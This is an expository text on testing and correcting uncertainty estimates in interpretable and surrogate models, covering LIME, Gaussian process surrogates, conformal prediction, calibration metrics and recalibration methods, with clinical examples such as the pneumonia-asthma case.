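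Logistic regression can also be overconfident when its form is exactly right. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove this for models without a penalty, assuming bell-shaped inputs and a number of variables d that grows in proportion to the number of cases n. When d/n is small, the gap between a stated probability above 50% and the true frequency is approximately

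C × d/n,

where C is positive and depends on the probability. In the standard theory, where d stays fixed while n grows, the error is about equally likely to go either way. Here it always makes predictions too extreme.

When a model has many variables, some coefficients fit noise in the training data. The fitted coefficient vector is then too long and points in a slightly wrong direction. Suppose the true vector has length 1, the fitted vector has length 1.2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. A patient with a predicted risk of 80% has fitted log-odds of 1.39. Among all patients with that predicted risk, the true log-odds vary around an average of 1.39 × 0.9/1.2 = 1.04, and the true risk averages about 73%.

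Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 variables and 400 to 10,000 cases. They also found it in a logistic regression on 25,000 small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, where the assumptions of the proof do not hold. Penalizing large coefficients generally reduces the overconfidence, but the penalty that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration.

For a model with ten variables and 5,000 cases, d/n is 0.002, so the effect should be negligible. That calculation is valid only if the ten variables were fixed in advance. If an algorithm picked them from 4,000 columns of medical records because they fitted the training data best, the search will have fitted some of the noise, and setting d to ten understates the effect.

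## Estimating uncertainty in a surrogate fitted to a black box

Software can compute the same intervals for a surrogate as for any other tree or GAM. But a surrogate learns from a black box's outputs, so a narrow interval may only show that the surrogate copies the black box well, including the black box's mistakes.

### Building a surrogate

A *global surrogate* imitates the black box for all patients. A hospital with a network that predicts length of stay can fit a small tree or a GAM to the network's predictions for past patients, which researchers call *distillation*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that algorithms that search for the best possible tree also work here, because they can use the black box's outputs in place of the actual outcomes.

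The hospital can also make up patient records, since the network will give a prediction for any combination of inputs. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) chooses new cases for the black box to label while growing a tree. Its trees had higher fidelity than CART trees at every size tested, and at larger sizes they overfitted much less.

A surrogate can sometimes match its black box exactly. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any random forest or boosted ensemble has an exact equivalent that is a single tree. But that tree may be too large to read, because even three trees with eight leaves each can divide patients into as many as 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 groups.

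A *local surrogate* imitates the black box only near one patient. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) notes that a simple model can achieve higher fidelity this way because it has a smaller region to cover. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. To explain the prediction for patient x, LIME creates many altered versions z of that patient and gets the black box's prediction f(z) for each. It weights them by their distance D from the patient,

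π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

and fits a linear model g with only a few variables to minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

With σ = 1, an altered patient at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, and one at distance 2 has 0.02.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts, almost always in the atheism class. This fault was not apparent from the accuracy figure, but anyone could confirm it by counting words, without having to trust LIME.

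### Two sources of error

If a patient's actual stay is y, the black box predicts f and the surrogate predicts g, then

y − g = (y − f) + (f − g).

The surrogate's error is the black box's error plus the surrogate's *infidelity*, f − g, where f is the black box's prediction and g is the surrogate's. Suppose the black box has a root-mean-square error of 3 days and the infidelity has a standard deviation of 1 day, with both errors normal, independent and centred on zero. The surrogate's error then has a standard deviation of √(9 + 1) = 3.16 days. A nominal 95% interval based only on infidelity extends 1.96 days either side of the prediction. That is 0.62 standard deviations of the surrogate's error, so the interval covers the actual stay about 46% of the time. An interval that covers 95% of stays has to extend 6.2 days either side.

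A more faithful surrogate makes this problem worse. If the infidelity fell to 0.1 days, the surrogate would be slightly more accurate, but the interval would shrink to 0.2 days on either side and cover only about 5% of stays.

The errors may not be independent. If their correlation is ρ, the surrogate's mean squared error is 9 + 1 + 6ρ, so its root-mean-square error can be anywhere from 2 to 4 days. If a small tree smooths away noise that the network learned, the errors partly cancel and the tree can be more accurate than the network. Checking for this requires recorded outcomes.

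If the hospital can run both models on a new patient, it can calculate the infidelity by subtracting one prediction from the other. An estimate is useful when the black box is slow, expensive or no longer available. The hospital can't know the black box's own error until the patient goes home.

### Which error each method measures

Engineers often use Gaussian process surrogates to replace simulations that take hours to run. Roberts, Dietze and Huggins (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference*, review the method. It starts from a prior mean m and a covariance k(x, x′), which is high for similar inputs and low for different ones. If the black box has given outputs f for a set of inputs X, the surrogate's mean and variance at a new input x are

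mean = m + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (f − m),

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x),

where K contains the covariances among the inputs in X, plus any noise in the outputs. The term subtracted from the variance is the amount by which the known outputs reduce the uncertainty. Far from X the covariances approach zero, so this term disappears and the variance returns to its prior value.

Suppose the hospital has run the black box on only one patient, a 60-year-old, and it predicted 8 days. The prior mean is 6 days, the prior standard deviation is 4 days, and the correlation between the predictions at two ages is exp(−(difference in years)² / 200). The last column adds the black box's error of 3 days, which we assume is the same at every age.

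| Age | Surrogate's mean | Standard deviation for the black box's output | Standard deviation for the actual stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 65 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 70 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 90 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

At age 60, the surrogate has no uncertainty about the black box's output, but it still typically misses the actual stay by 3 days. The Gaussian process variance measures only how far the surrogate may be from the black box. Roberts and colleagues likewise treat a surrogate's variance as uncertainty about the simulation, and add observation noise separately when predicting a measurement. Most Gaussian processes are also hard to interpret unless developers build them as a sum of curves.

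The bootstrap measures different things depending on what the analyst repeats. If she keeps the black box fixed and refits only the surrogate to resampled cases, she measures how much of the mismatch between the two models comes from her choice of cases. If she also retrains the black box each time, she captures the part of the black box's error that comes from limited training data, but not the noise in the outcomes. Neither version detects a surrogate of the wrong form. For example, a network may correctly learn that patients have a reaction when they take exactly one of two drugs. A GAM distilled from it with one curve per drug will still get a very narrow bootstrap interval around 50%, although the network's predictions are close to 0% or 100%.

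Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, reran LIME 100 times on the same cases. Their artificial data had six regions, and in each region three of the eight variables determined the outcome. Different runs sometimes selected different variables. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the variables that separated the regions rather than those that determined the outcome within them. For one case, LIME selected the right variables when the neighbourhood was ten times narrower. Rerunning LIME at the original width would not have revealed that the explanation depended on this setting.

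Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS and ran LIME on it 50 times. LIME consistently selected race and age, among other features. They considered these explanations trustworthy and took them as a sign that COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features. But consistent runs only show that LIME's sampling error is small. The forest could have used race as a substitute for other variables that COMPAS uses, which is the same weakness Rudin found in ProPublica's linear model.

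BayesLIME, from Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimates this kind of uncertainty without reruns. It models the black box's output as

f(z) = φ·z + ε,

where φ contains LIME's coefficients and ε is the misfit, whose variance is larger for altered cases further from the original. It gives an interval for each coefficient and an estimate of the misfit. In one example from the COMPAS data, 100 altered cases left the intervals overlapping, so the most important variable was unclear, while 2,000 showed that it was being female. With more and more altered cases the coefficient intervals shrink to nothing, but the misfit settles at the error of the best local linear model.

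BayesLIME therefore measures two parts of the infidelity near one case, but not the black box's error. Slack and colleagues found that 95% intervals from 100 altered cases contained LIME's estimate from 10,000 altered cases between 91% and 97% of the time, depending on the data. This is good evidence that the intervals capture sampling error, but it does not test whether LIME's estimate describes the black box well. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail where the black box is strongly curved.

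*Conformal prediction* sets the width of an interval from a model's errors on held-out cases, so the interval measures error relative to the values in those cases. *ConfEviSurrogate* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out outputs from simulations of oceans, fluids and the universe. Its intervals cover the simulation's output at the chosen rate, but they would not widen if an ocean simulation were always two degrees too warm.

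If the hospital uses recorded stays instead, the held-out errors are values of y − g, which include both the black box's error and the infidelity, regardless of how the two are correlated. In the example, this gives roughly the correct 6.2 days either side. But the hospital needs enough patients with known outcomes, and it can't replace them with invented ones.

### Rebuilding the black box from its explanations

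Many explanations do not make predictions, so their fidelity is harder to measure. Selbæk and Hammer turn each explanation into one curve per variable, add up the curves, and compare the sum with the black box's predictions for unseen cases. They fit only a constant, so that a good score reflects the explanation and not extra training.

Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods. *Partial dependence* sets everyone's age to 60, averages the black box's predictions, and repeats this for other ages. *Accumulated local effects* adds up how the predictions change as age moves through narrow intervals, using only the cases in each interval. *SHAP* takes the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction, and splits it into a contribution from each input variable. For SHAP and the fourth method, *LIME*, they averaged each variable's contributions across people with similar values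 of that variable to get a curve.

On 13 real datasets, with four types of black box, the rebuilt predictions matched the black box's with an average R² of 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for accumulated local effects, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. An R² of 0.80 leaves 20% of the variance of the black box's predictions unexplained, so the typical infidelity is about √0.20, or 45%, of their standard deviation. Some of this is unavoidable, because no sum of one-variable curves can reproduce an interaction. LIME scored low partly because its default settings shrink the coefficients, and rescaling its curves raised its R² to 0.76.

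The ranking depended on whether the variables were related. If they are independent, Selbæk and Hammer prove that the partial dependence curves add up to the best possible one-curve-per-variable summary. SHAP was accordingly slightly worse than partial dependence on each of five artificial datasets with independent variables, but it was better on 12 of the 13 real datasets. When variables are related, partial dependence includes the black box's predictions for impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old who received a diagnosis 30 years ago, and these predictions distort the curve.

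Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose, by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, and checked whether six quality measures rated the undamaged versions better. Their own measure did so 97% of the time, and an older one, faithfulness correlation, did so 98% of the time. Complexity and sparseness, two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on few variables, did so only 32% and 35% of the time. Another published measure, infidelity, worked on noisy curves but rated shuffled curves better than intact ones in about two-thirds of cases, because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects. Random damage is probably easier to detect than a plausible mistake, such as attributing the effect of age to race, so passing this test is a minimum requirement.

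Explanations can also change when the training data change. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, trained models on 100 random splits of each dataset and compared which variables ranked as most important. These rankings were less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings. No method was the most stable on every dataset. The study did not test LIME, but it did include simple models, which were not consistently more stable than complex ones. Because the models were retrained each time, some changes in the rankings may accurately reflect differences between the models. A small tree can also change from one sample to the next, but a reader can still see exactly how each version makes its predictions.

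### When a surrogate may decide

Rudin objects that if an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people cannot trust any of them. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports trees that agreed with a deep network in 89% of cases on average, but it considers perfect agreement undesirable because the network should be free to depart from the tree on difficult examples. That is a good reason to use the network, but it means that the tree tends to be wrong about the difficult cases, where people may most need an explanation.

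Selbæk and Hammer reply that an accurate black box with tested explanations may give up little. On their classification datasets, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a GAM and 0.895 for the predictions rebuilt from SHAP. This answer is reasonable for someone who wants to know what generally drives the predictions, but it does not meet Rudin's objection, because the explanations can be wrong for many people even when the average is good. Selbæk and Hammer themselves say that a fidelity score cannot settle whether a model is auditable or whether people can contest a decision.

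A hospital can use a distilled tree to make decisions if it tests the tree and its intervals on recorded outcomes, as it would any other model. The tree's fidelity to the black box then no longer matters. The hospital should also fit a tree directly to the outcomes and compare the two. The distilled tree may be better because the black box can label extra cases and smooth out noise, or worse because the tree copied the black box's mistakes.

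If the black box makes the decisions, the surrogate should be used only to describe it. The surrogate can suggest possible faults, such as reliance on the word "Posting", that somebody can then check directly. It cannot prove that the black box does not use race, and it is a poor source of official reasons for decisions. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant because its black box estimates a 40% risk of default, while the surrogate estimates 12%. The surrogate's rule would explain an approval, not the rejection. Even if both estimates were 40%, this would not show that the black box used the surrogate's rule.

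## Testing and correcting the uncertainty estimates

The same tests apply to a deep network, a GAM or a surrogate, because they require only predictions and recorded outcomes. A hospital should divide the patients it did not use for training into a *calibration set*, to correct the model's estimates, and a *test set*, to check the result. Checking the estimates on the same patients used to correct them would make the estimates look better than they are.

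The hospital also needs to know what the model's numbers mean. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examined five language models that give a probability for each answer on a fixed list, along with a separate number labelled "confidence". For four of the five models, this number was one minus the entropy of the probabilities divided by the highest possible entropy, so it added no information to the probabilities. In one example about emergency care, a model gave 89.6% to "immediate", 6.1% to "urgent" and 4.3% to "non-urgent", with a confidence of 0.632, which a nurse might misread as a 63% chance that the answer is right. Asking the smallest model two questions in one request, instead of separately, also changed between 12% and 22% of its yes-or-no answers. The test should therefore use the settings the hospital will use in practice.

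### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A *reliability diagram* compares predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurred. The analyst sorts the test patients into bins with similar predictions, then plots each bin's average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of its patients who had the outcome on the vertical axis. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the predictions in that bin were too high. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients and a readmission model that always predicts one of four risks.

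| Predicted risk | Patients | Readmitted | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 60 | 15% | 5 points |
| 30% | 300 | 60 | 20% | 10 points |
| 60% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients n_k in each bin:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) × |average prediction in bin k − observed share in bin k|.

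Here it is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 8 percentage points.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With two bins, one below 50% and one above, it falls to 2 points, because predictions that are too high partly offset those that are too low within each bin. With a single bin it is zero, because the model predicted 340 readmissions in total and there were 340.

Very small bins, by contrast, inflate the ECE. If every bin held just ten patients with a true and predicted risk of 30%, the ECE would average about 11 percentage points by chance, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. With 1,000 patients per bin, it would average about 1 point. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the bins and the number of cases are similar.

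An analyst can estimate how much of an ECE is due to chance by simulating outcomes from the model's own probabilities many times and calculating the ECE each time. In each simulation, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has a 30% chance of being readmitted. In the example with four bins, the simulated ECEs would average about 2 points, so the actual ECE of 8 points is good evidence of miscalibration.

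Another check needs no bins. The analyst fits a logistic regression with the model's prediction as its only input:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction.

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The *Cox test* checks whether the intercept and slope differ from 0 and 1, respectively, by more than chance would explain.

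A test like this can easily miss a small error. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known. The Cox test detected the error only about 40% of the time when predicted risks were off by 1 percentage point on average, and about 98% of the time when they were off by 5 points. A hospital that gets a non-significant result should therefore also check the width of the interval around the slope.

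### Scores that also measure discrimination

Predicting a 34% risk for every patient would give an ECE of zero in the example. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 methods on the yes-or-no tasks in TabArena. One method likewise gave every case the average risk, and it had the best average rank on a calibration measure related to the ECE.

The *Brier score* avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When all predictions within a bin are equal, it splits into three parts:

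Brier score = Σ_k w_k (p_k − o_k)² − Σ_k w_k (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o),

where w_k is the share of patients in bin k, p_k is their predicted risk, o_k is their observed share of readmissions and o is the overall share. The first part is the calibration error. The second is the *resolution*, which measures how well the model separates patients with high and low risks. The third depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every model.

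The four-bin model scores 0.007 − 0.067 + 0.224 = 0.164 (lower is better). The constant prediction of 34% scores 0.224, because it has no resolution. Perfect calibration would improve the four-bin model's score by only 0.007, so a hospital that wants better predictions has more to gain from improving resolution.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare correction methods. A correction that uses only the model's prediction cannot separate two patients who received the same prediction, so any reduction in the Brier score must come from better calibration. A correction that raises the score has done more harm than good, even if the ECE fell.

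The *log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the squared error used in the Brier score. If a model predicts a 99% risk and the event does not happen, the squared error is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At 99.99%, the squared error is still about 1, but the log loss doubles to 9.2. At 100%, the log loss is infinite, which is why Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score. Both scores are *proper*, meaning that the expected score is best when the model predicts the true probability.

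### Three ways to correct probabilities

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every prediction by one number, T. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another:

temperature scaling: corrected log-odds = log-odds / T,

Platt scaling: corrected log-odds = α × log-odds + β.

Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes a 90% risk to 75% and a 10% risk to 25%, and leaves a 50% risk the same. With more than two classes, it divides all the logits by T before the softmax. The analyst picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains. Platt scaling uses the same regression as the test of the intercept and slope, so the analyst can measure and correct the error with one fit.

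*Isotonic regression* fits a step function to the outcomes without assuming a formula, requiring only that the function never fall as the prediction rises. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 20% were readmitted 25% of the time, and an equal number with a predicted risk of 30% were readmitted only 15% of the time. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives everyone in them a risk of 20%.

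For the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, the three corrections give the following risks.

| Original | Observed | Temperature (T = 1.12) | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 32% | 31% | 20% |
| 60% | 70% | 59% | 57% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 88% | 86% | 80% |

The errors in this example go up and down, so stretching and shifting the log-odds hardly helps. Isotonic regression matches the observed shares exactly. This helps when each bin has hundreds of patients, but with fewer patients it would also fit chance differences.

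Temperature scaling preserves the order of patients by predicted risk, and therefore the AUC. It also keeps each predicted risk on the same side of 50% for yes-or-no outcomes, and keeps the same top class when there are more classes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that it therefore cannot reduce accuracy. Platt scaling also preserves the order if its slope α is positive, but it can move patients across the 50% line. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two patients, but it can give them the same risk, which may change the AUC slightly.

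Ebrahim's simulations indicate roughly how much data a correction needs. In one scenario, TabPFN-3.5 learned from 500 patients, 10% of whom had the event, and its predicted risks were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Correcting the intercept and slope with only 100 further patients increased the error to 3.5 points. With 500 further patients, the same correction kept the error about the same or reduced it slightly. Isotonic regression was the worst option with either sample size. When a model had already learned from 3,000 patients in the same population, even correcting it with 500 more usually made it worse. Ebrahim recommends correcting the intercept and slope with at least 500 local patients if the original sample was small or came from a different population.

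The choice of software also matters, because versions of Platt scaling differ. Berta and colleagues tested two of them on the combinations with yes-or-no outcomes among nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. The version that works on log-odds was one of the three best corrections for such outcomes. The version in the popular scikit-learn library works directly on the probabilities, and it made the older tabular models' predictions worse. One reason may be that no values of α and β make this version leave a well-calibrated model unchanged. Smooth corrections generally did better than those using bins or steps.

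Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling improved the log loss in only half of their cases. *Beta calibration*, which has three parameters and weights log p and log(1 − p) separately, improved it in 67%. But models that were already good, including the EBM and CatBoost, rarely benefited from any correction. This may be partly because each correction left less data for training the model. A team with little data can avoid this problem by training on four-fifths of the data, predicting the remaining fifth, and repeating until every record has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

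### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* works with any model and produces an interval for the length of a hospital stay, which correcting a probability does not. Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration patients and wants intervals that miss the actual stay 10% of the time.

First, it calculates a score for each calibration patient, such as the absolute difference between the predicted and actual stay. Then it sorts the scores and takes the one at position

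k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where n is the number of calibration patients, δ is the error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 patients and a 10% error rate, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 5.2 days, the interval for a new patient with a predicted stay of 8 days runs from 2.8 to 13.2 days.

This works because the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when sorted with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance (slightly more if there are ties) of being no larger than the 90th smallest of those 99 errors. This holds even if the model is wrong or the errors do not follow a bell curve.

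When the model predicts classes, the score can be one minus the probability it gave to the true class. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7. The set for a new patient then includes every class with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 55% to going home, 35% to a rehabilitation clinic and 10% to a nursing home, the set contains home and the clinic.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient and the calibration patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. This is true if they all come independently from the same population, but may not be if the hospital has since opened a trauma unit.

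The guarantee is also an average over all new patients, so it allows the earlier situation in which a model's intervals cover 93% of adults and 63% of children. It is an average over possible calibration sets too. The intervals' long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 patients and about 1 point for sets of 999.

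A bad model can have the same coverage as a good one, but its intervals will be wider. If the 90th smallest error is 5.2 days for a GAM and 4.7 days for a neural network, both sets of intervals should cover 90% of stays, and the network's will be about 10% narrower. Conformal prediction therefore gives no reason to prefer an interpretable model and, if anything, favours the more accurate one.

These intervals have the same width for everyone. The hospital can vary the width by dividing each error by the model's estimate of the standard deviation for that patient. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.8, a patient with an estimated standard deviation of 2 days gets an interval that extends 3.6 days on either side of the prediction, and a patient with 5 days gets one that extends 9 days. Coverage is 90% on average even if the estimates are poor, but good estimates make the intervals wider for patients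 whose outcomes are harder to predict.

### Coverage and calibration in subgroups

To guarantee coverage for both adults and children, the hospital can repeat the procedure for each group, using only that group's errors. This *group-wise* version needs at least nine calibration patients per group for 90% coverage, and with exactly nine it uses the largest error. The guarantee applies only to groups chosen in advance. No method can guarantee useful intervals with the right coverage for every individual case without stronger assumptions.

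A subgroup's coverage is the share of its patients whose intervals contain the actual stay. If the intervals do so for 168 of 200 test patients over 80, coverage is 84%, with a Wilson interval from 78% to 88%. This is good evidence that coverage for these patients is below 90%. With 17 of 20 patients, coverage is 85%, but the Wilson interval runs from 64% to 95%, which is too wide to show whether coverage is below 90%. An analyst who checks 20 groups this way should expect about one false alarm, and should test a suspicious group again on new patients.

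The same applies to probabilities. If men and women with a predicted risk of 30% have true risks of 20% and 40% respectively, none of the three corrections can fix the error for both groups, because each correction changes identical predictions to the same new value. The hospital would need a separate correction for each sex.

When the analyst does not know which groups to check, Gollakota and colleagues suggest using loss prediction, described earlier, as an audit. If an ordinary regression predicts the patients' squared errors better than the model's own risks imply, some group's probabilities are wrong. In their experiments, the regression's advantage was larger in subgroups with worse calibration. The audit cannot detect errors in predicted risks of 50%, because the squared error is then 0.25 whatever happens and no regression can predict it better. Gollakota and colleagues recommend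 repeating the audit with loss functions that have this problem at other risks.

### Changing conditions

As with accuracy, the hospital should test the intervals on its most recent year of patients or, if possible, on another hospital's patients, because a random test set alone is not enough. If only the mix of patients differs, the analyst can give more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new ones. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, she needs new outcome data.

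Once the model is in use, the simplest way to monitor it is to count the stays that fall outside their intervals. With 200 discharges a month and 90% intervals, the expected count is about 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2. A hospital could investigate whenever the count reaches 33, which is just over three standard deviations above 20. It should also refit the intercept and slope regularly, because the count doesn't test the model's probabilities.

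Outcomes can arrive late or not at all. Predictions of six-month survival can't be fully checked for six months, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Predictions can also change the outcomes. If doctors give extra care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission and the care works, fewer of them will be readmitted, and a good model will appear to overestimate risk.

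Until outcomes arrive, the hospital can monitor for unusual inputs, but these do not always make predictions worse. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) addresses this problem for TabPFN and TabICL, another tabular foundation model. It compares a new warning signal with 15 existing ones on 14 datasets. After a shift, accuracy collapses on some of these datasets and barely changes on others. The main measure is the share of harmful cases that a signal catches at a 5% false alarm rate. At that rate, a hospital that checked the signal every week would get two or three false alarms a year.

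### Are simpler models better calibrated?

If interpretable models gave more reliable probabilities, this could make up for some of their lost accuracy. The idea that complex models are overconfident comes largely from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, even though the newer networks made fewer mistakes. Depth, width and some common training techniques all affected calibration.

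These nine-year-old results came from images and documents, and recent networks are often better calibrated. Guo and colleagues also showed that temperature scaling, which adjusts one number, was often the most effective correction. Many image networks still need correction. In Berta and colleagues' image benchmarks, uncorrected predictions beat fewer than 20% of the corrections they were compared with. For the eight older tabular models, mostly tree ensembles and neural networks but also logistic regression, the figure was about 50%, so there was little to correct.

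Simple models can be overconfident too, as Bai and colleagues proved for logistic regression with many variables. Their form can also be wrong for the data. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) tested a binned linear model, two kinds of GAM and the EBM on predicting how often drivers make claims. All of them had significant errors in a calibration test. The predictions were accurate up to about 0.03 claims and became clearly wrong from about 0.06, although few drivers had predictions that high.

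In Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison, the best uncorrected models by log loss were TabICL, CatBoost, an older version of TabPFN and the EBM. Apart from the constant prediction, the same four led on the binned calibration measure. They include one interpretable model, the EBM, but not logistic regression. Manokhin and Grønhaug did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and log loss rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

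Other studies favour tabular foundation models more clearly. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for these models, reports an ECE below 5 points for TabPFN, while tree ensembles often exceeded 8. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tested models on images, text and audio that other networks had converted to lists of numbers. Logistic regression was slightly more accurate than TabPFN by average rank but had worse calibration, and it would not have been interpretable on such inputs.

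Ebrahim's study is the most direct test because it used simulated data, where the true risks are known, unlike in real data. It compared three foundation models with five conventional methods in 58 scenarios, which differed in the number of patients, how common the event was and how the risk depended on the inputs. The main comparison was with Firth logistic regression, which has a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite when there are few events.

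With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, the logistic regression was overconfident, with a typical calibration slope of 0.72 to 0.75. TabPFN-3.5 was closer to the ideal slope of 1 and, if anything, too cautious, with slopes between 1.02 and 1.19 for 200 or 500 patients. The GAM had the worst calibration with 200 patients because it has to estimate whole curves, which requires more data. Its predicted risks were off by 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for the logistic regression.

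With 3,000 patients, the logistic regression and TabPFN-3.5 were about equally good. At event rates of 10% and 30%, however, between 17% and 37% of the samples still gave a model that did not meet Ebrahim's standard for the average risk, intercept and slope. TabICLv2 failed to meet the standard much more often. Its developers had set its softmax temperature to 0.9, which makes all its predictions more extreme. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the share of samples that met the standard from about 10% to between 62% and 71%.

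### After the same correction

Comparing two models fairly requires correcting both in the same way. When Ebrahim corrected the intercept and slope of each model using 500 further patients, all three foundation models matched the logistic regression in every scenario where they ran. These matches are approximate, because a difference in average error of up to 1 percentage point, or 0.3 points for the rarest events, counted as a match. By the same standard, even the true risks matched the uncorrected logistic regression in only 12 of the 48 main scenarios.

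Correcting only some models can change which one appears best calibrated. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, temperature scaling lowered the other models' expected calibration error to that of uncorrected TabPFN, but TabPFN also improved and stayed ahead. *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper behind the BeyondArena benchmark, applied the same correction to all its models on multiclass tasks, including some with a shift between training and test data. The tree ensembles improved significantly, while TabPFN-2.6 and the neural network RealMLP got worse. A team that compares an interpretable model with uncorrected boosted trees may therefore credit the interpretable model with an advantage that would disappear after a few minutes spent correcting the trees.

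Ebrahim compared logistic regression with foundation models on real patients in two cases where the event rate changed between populations, a shift that might be expected to favor the simpler model. Logistic regression had smaller errors than uncorrected TabPFN-3.5 in both cases, but only by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. In a stroke trial, 80% of the patients used to develop the models had died or become dependent on care, compared with 55% of the new patients, and the predicted risks from both types of model were off by 20 to 22 points. In the sepsis case, the event rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, and the errors were 12 to 14 points. Correcting all the models with data from 500 local patients reduced the errors to about 2 points for stroke and 3 for sepsis.

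Several studies with different methods found no general calibration advantage for simple models, so the evidence against one is fairly strong. The evidence that no advantage remains after correction is weaker. It comes mainly from one preprint, which tested the correction with logistic regression rather than a GAM and included only an exploratory analysis of real patients. None of these studies compares an EBM with a current foundation model on shifted data after correcting both.

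Once two models are equally well calibrated, any difference in their Brier scores comes from resolution, where the more accurate model usually has the advantage. But an interpretable model stays readable after its probabilities are corrected. A scoring system only needs a new table for converting points into risks, and Platt scaling turns a GAM into another GAM. For the imaginary 22-year-old whose log-odds were −0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.1, a correction with α = 0.8 and β = −0.1 gives −0.5 + 0.56 + 0.72 = 0.78, which lowers his estimated risk of arrest from 75% to 69%. His lawyer can still see how much his age and his record each contribute.

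## Auditing the model

*Auditability* is the degree to which an outsider can check how a model reaches its predictions, find faults and trace them to a cause. Good test results can't reveal every fault, because reliability diagrams and AUCs compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and models sometimes learn misleading patterns from those outcomes. The best-known example comes from models for patients with pneumonia.

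### The pneumonia models

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

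The project also tested a program that learned readable rules. One rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. This contradicts medical knowledge, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics with pneumonia home, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

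Testing the rule on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem. The held-out asthmatics had received intensive care too, so low predicted risks for them were accurate and well calibrated.

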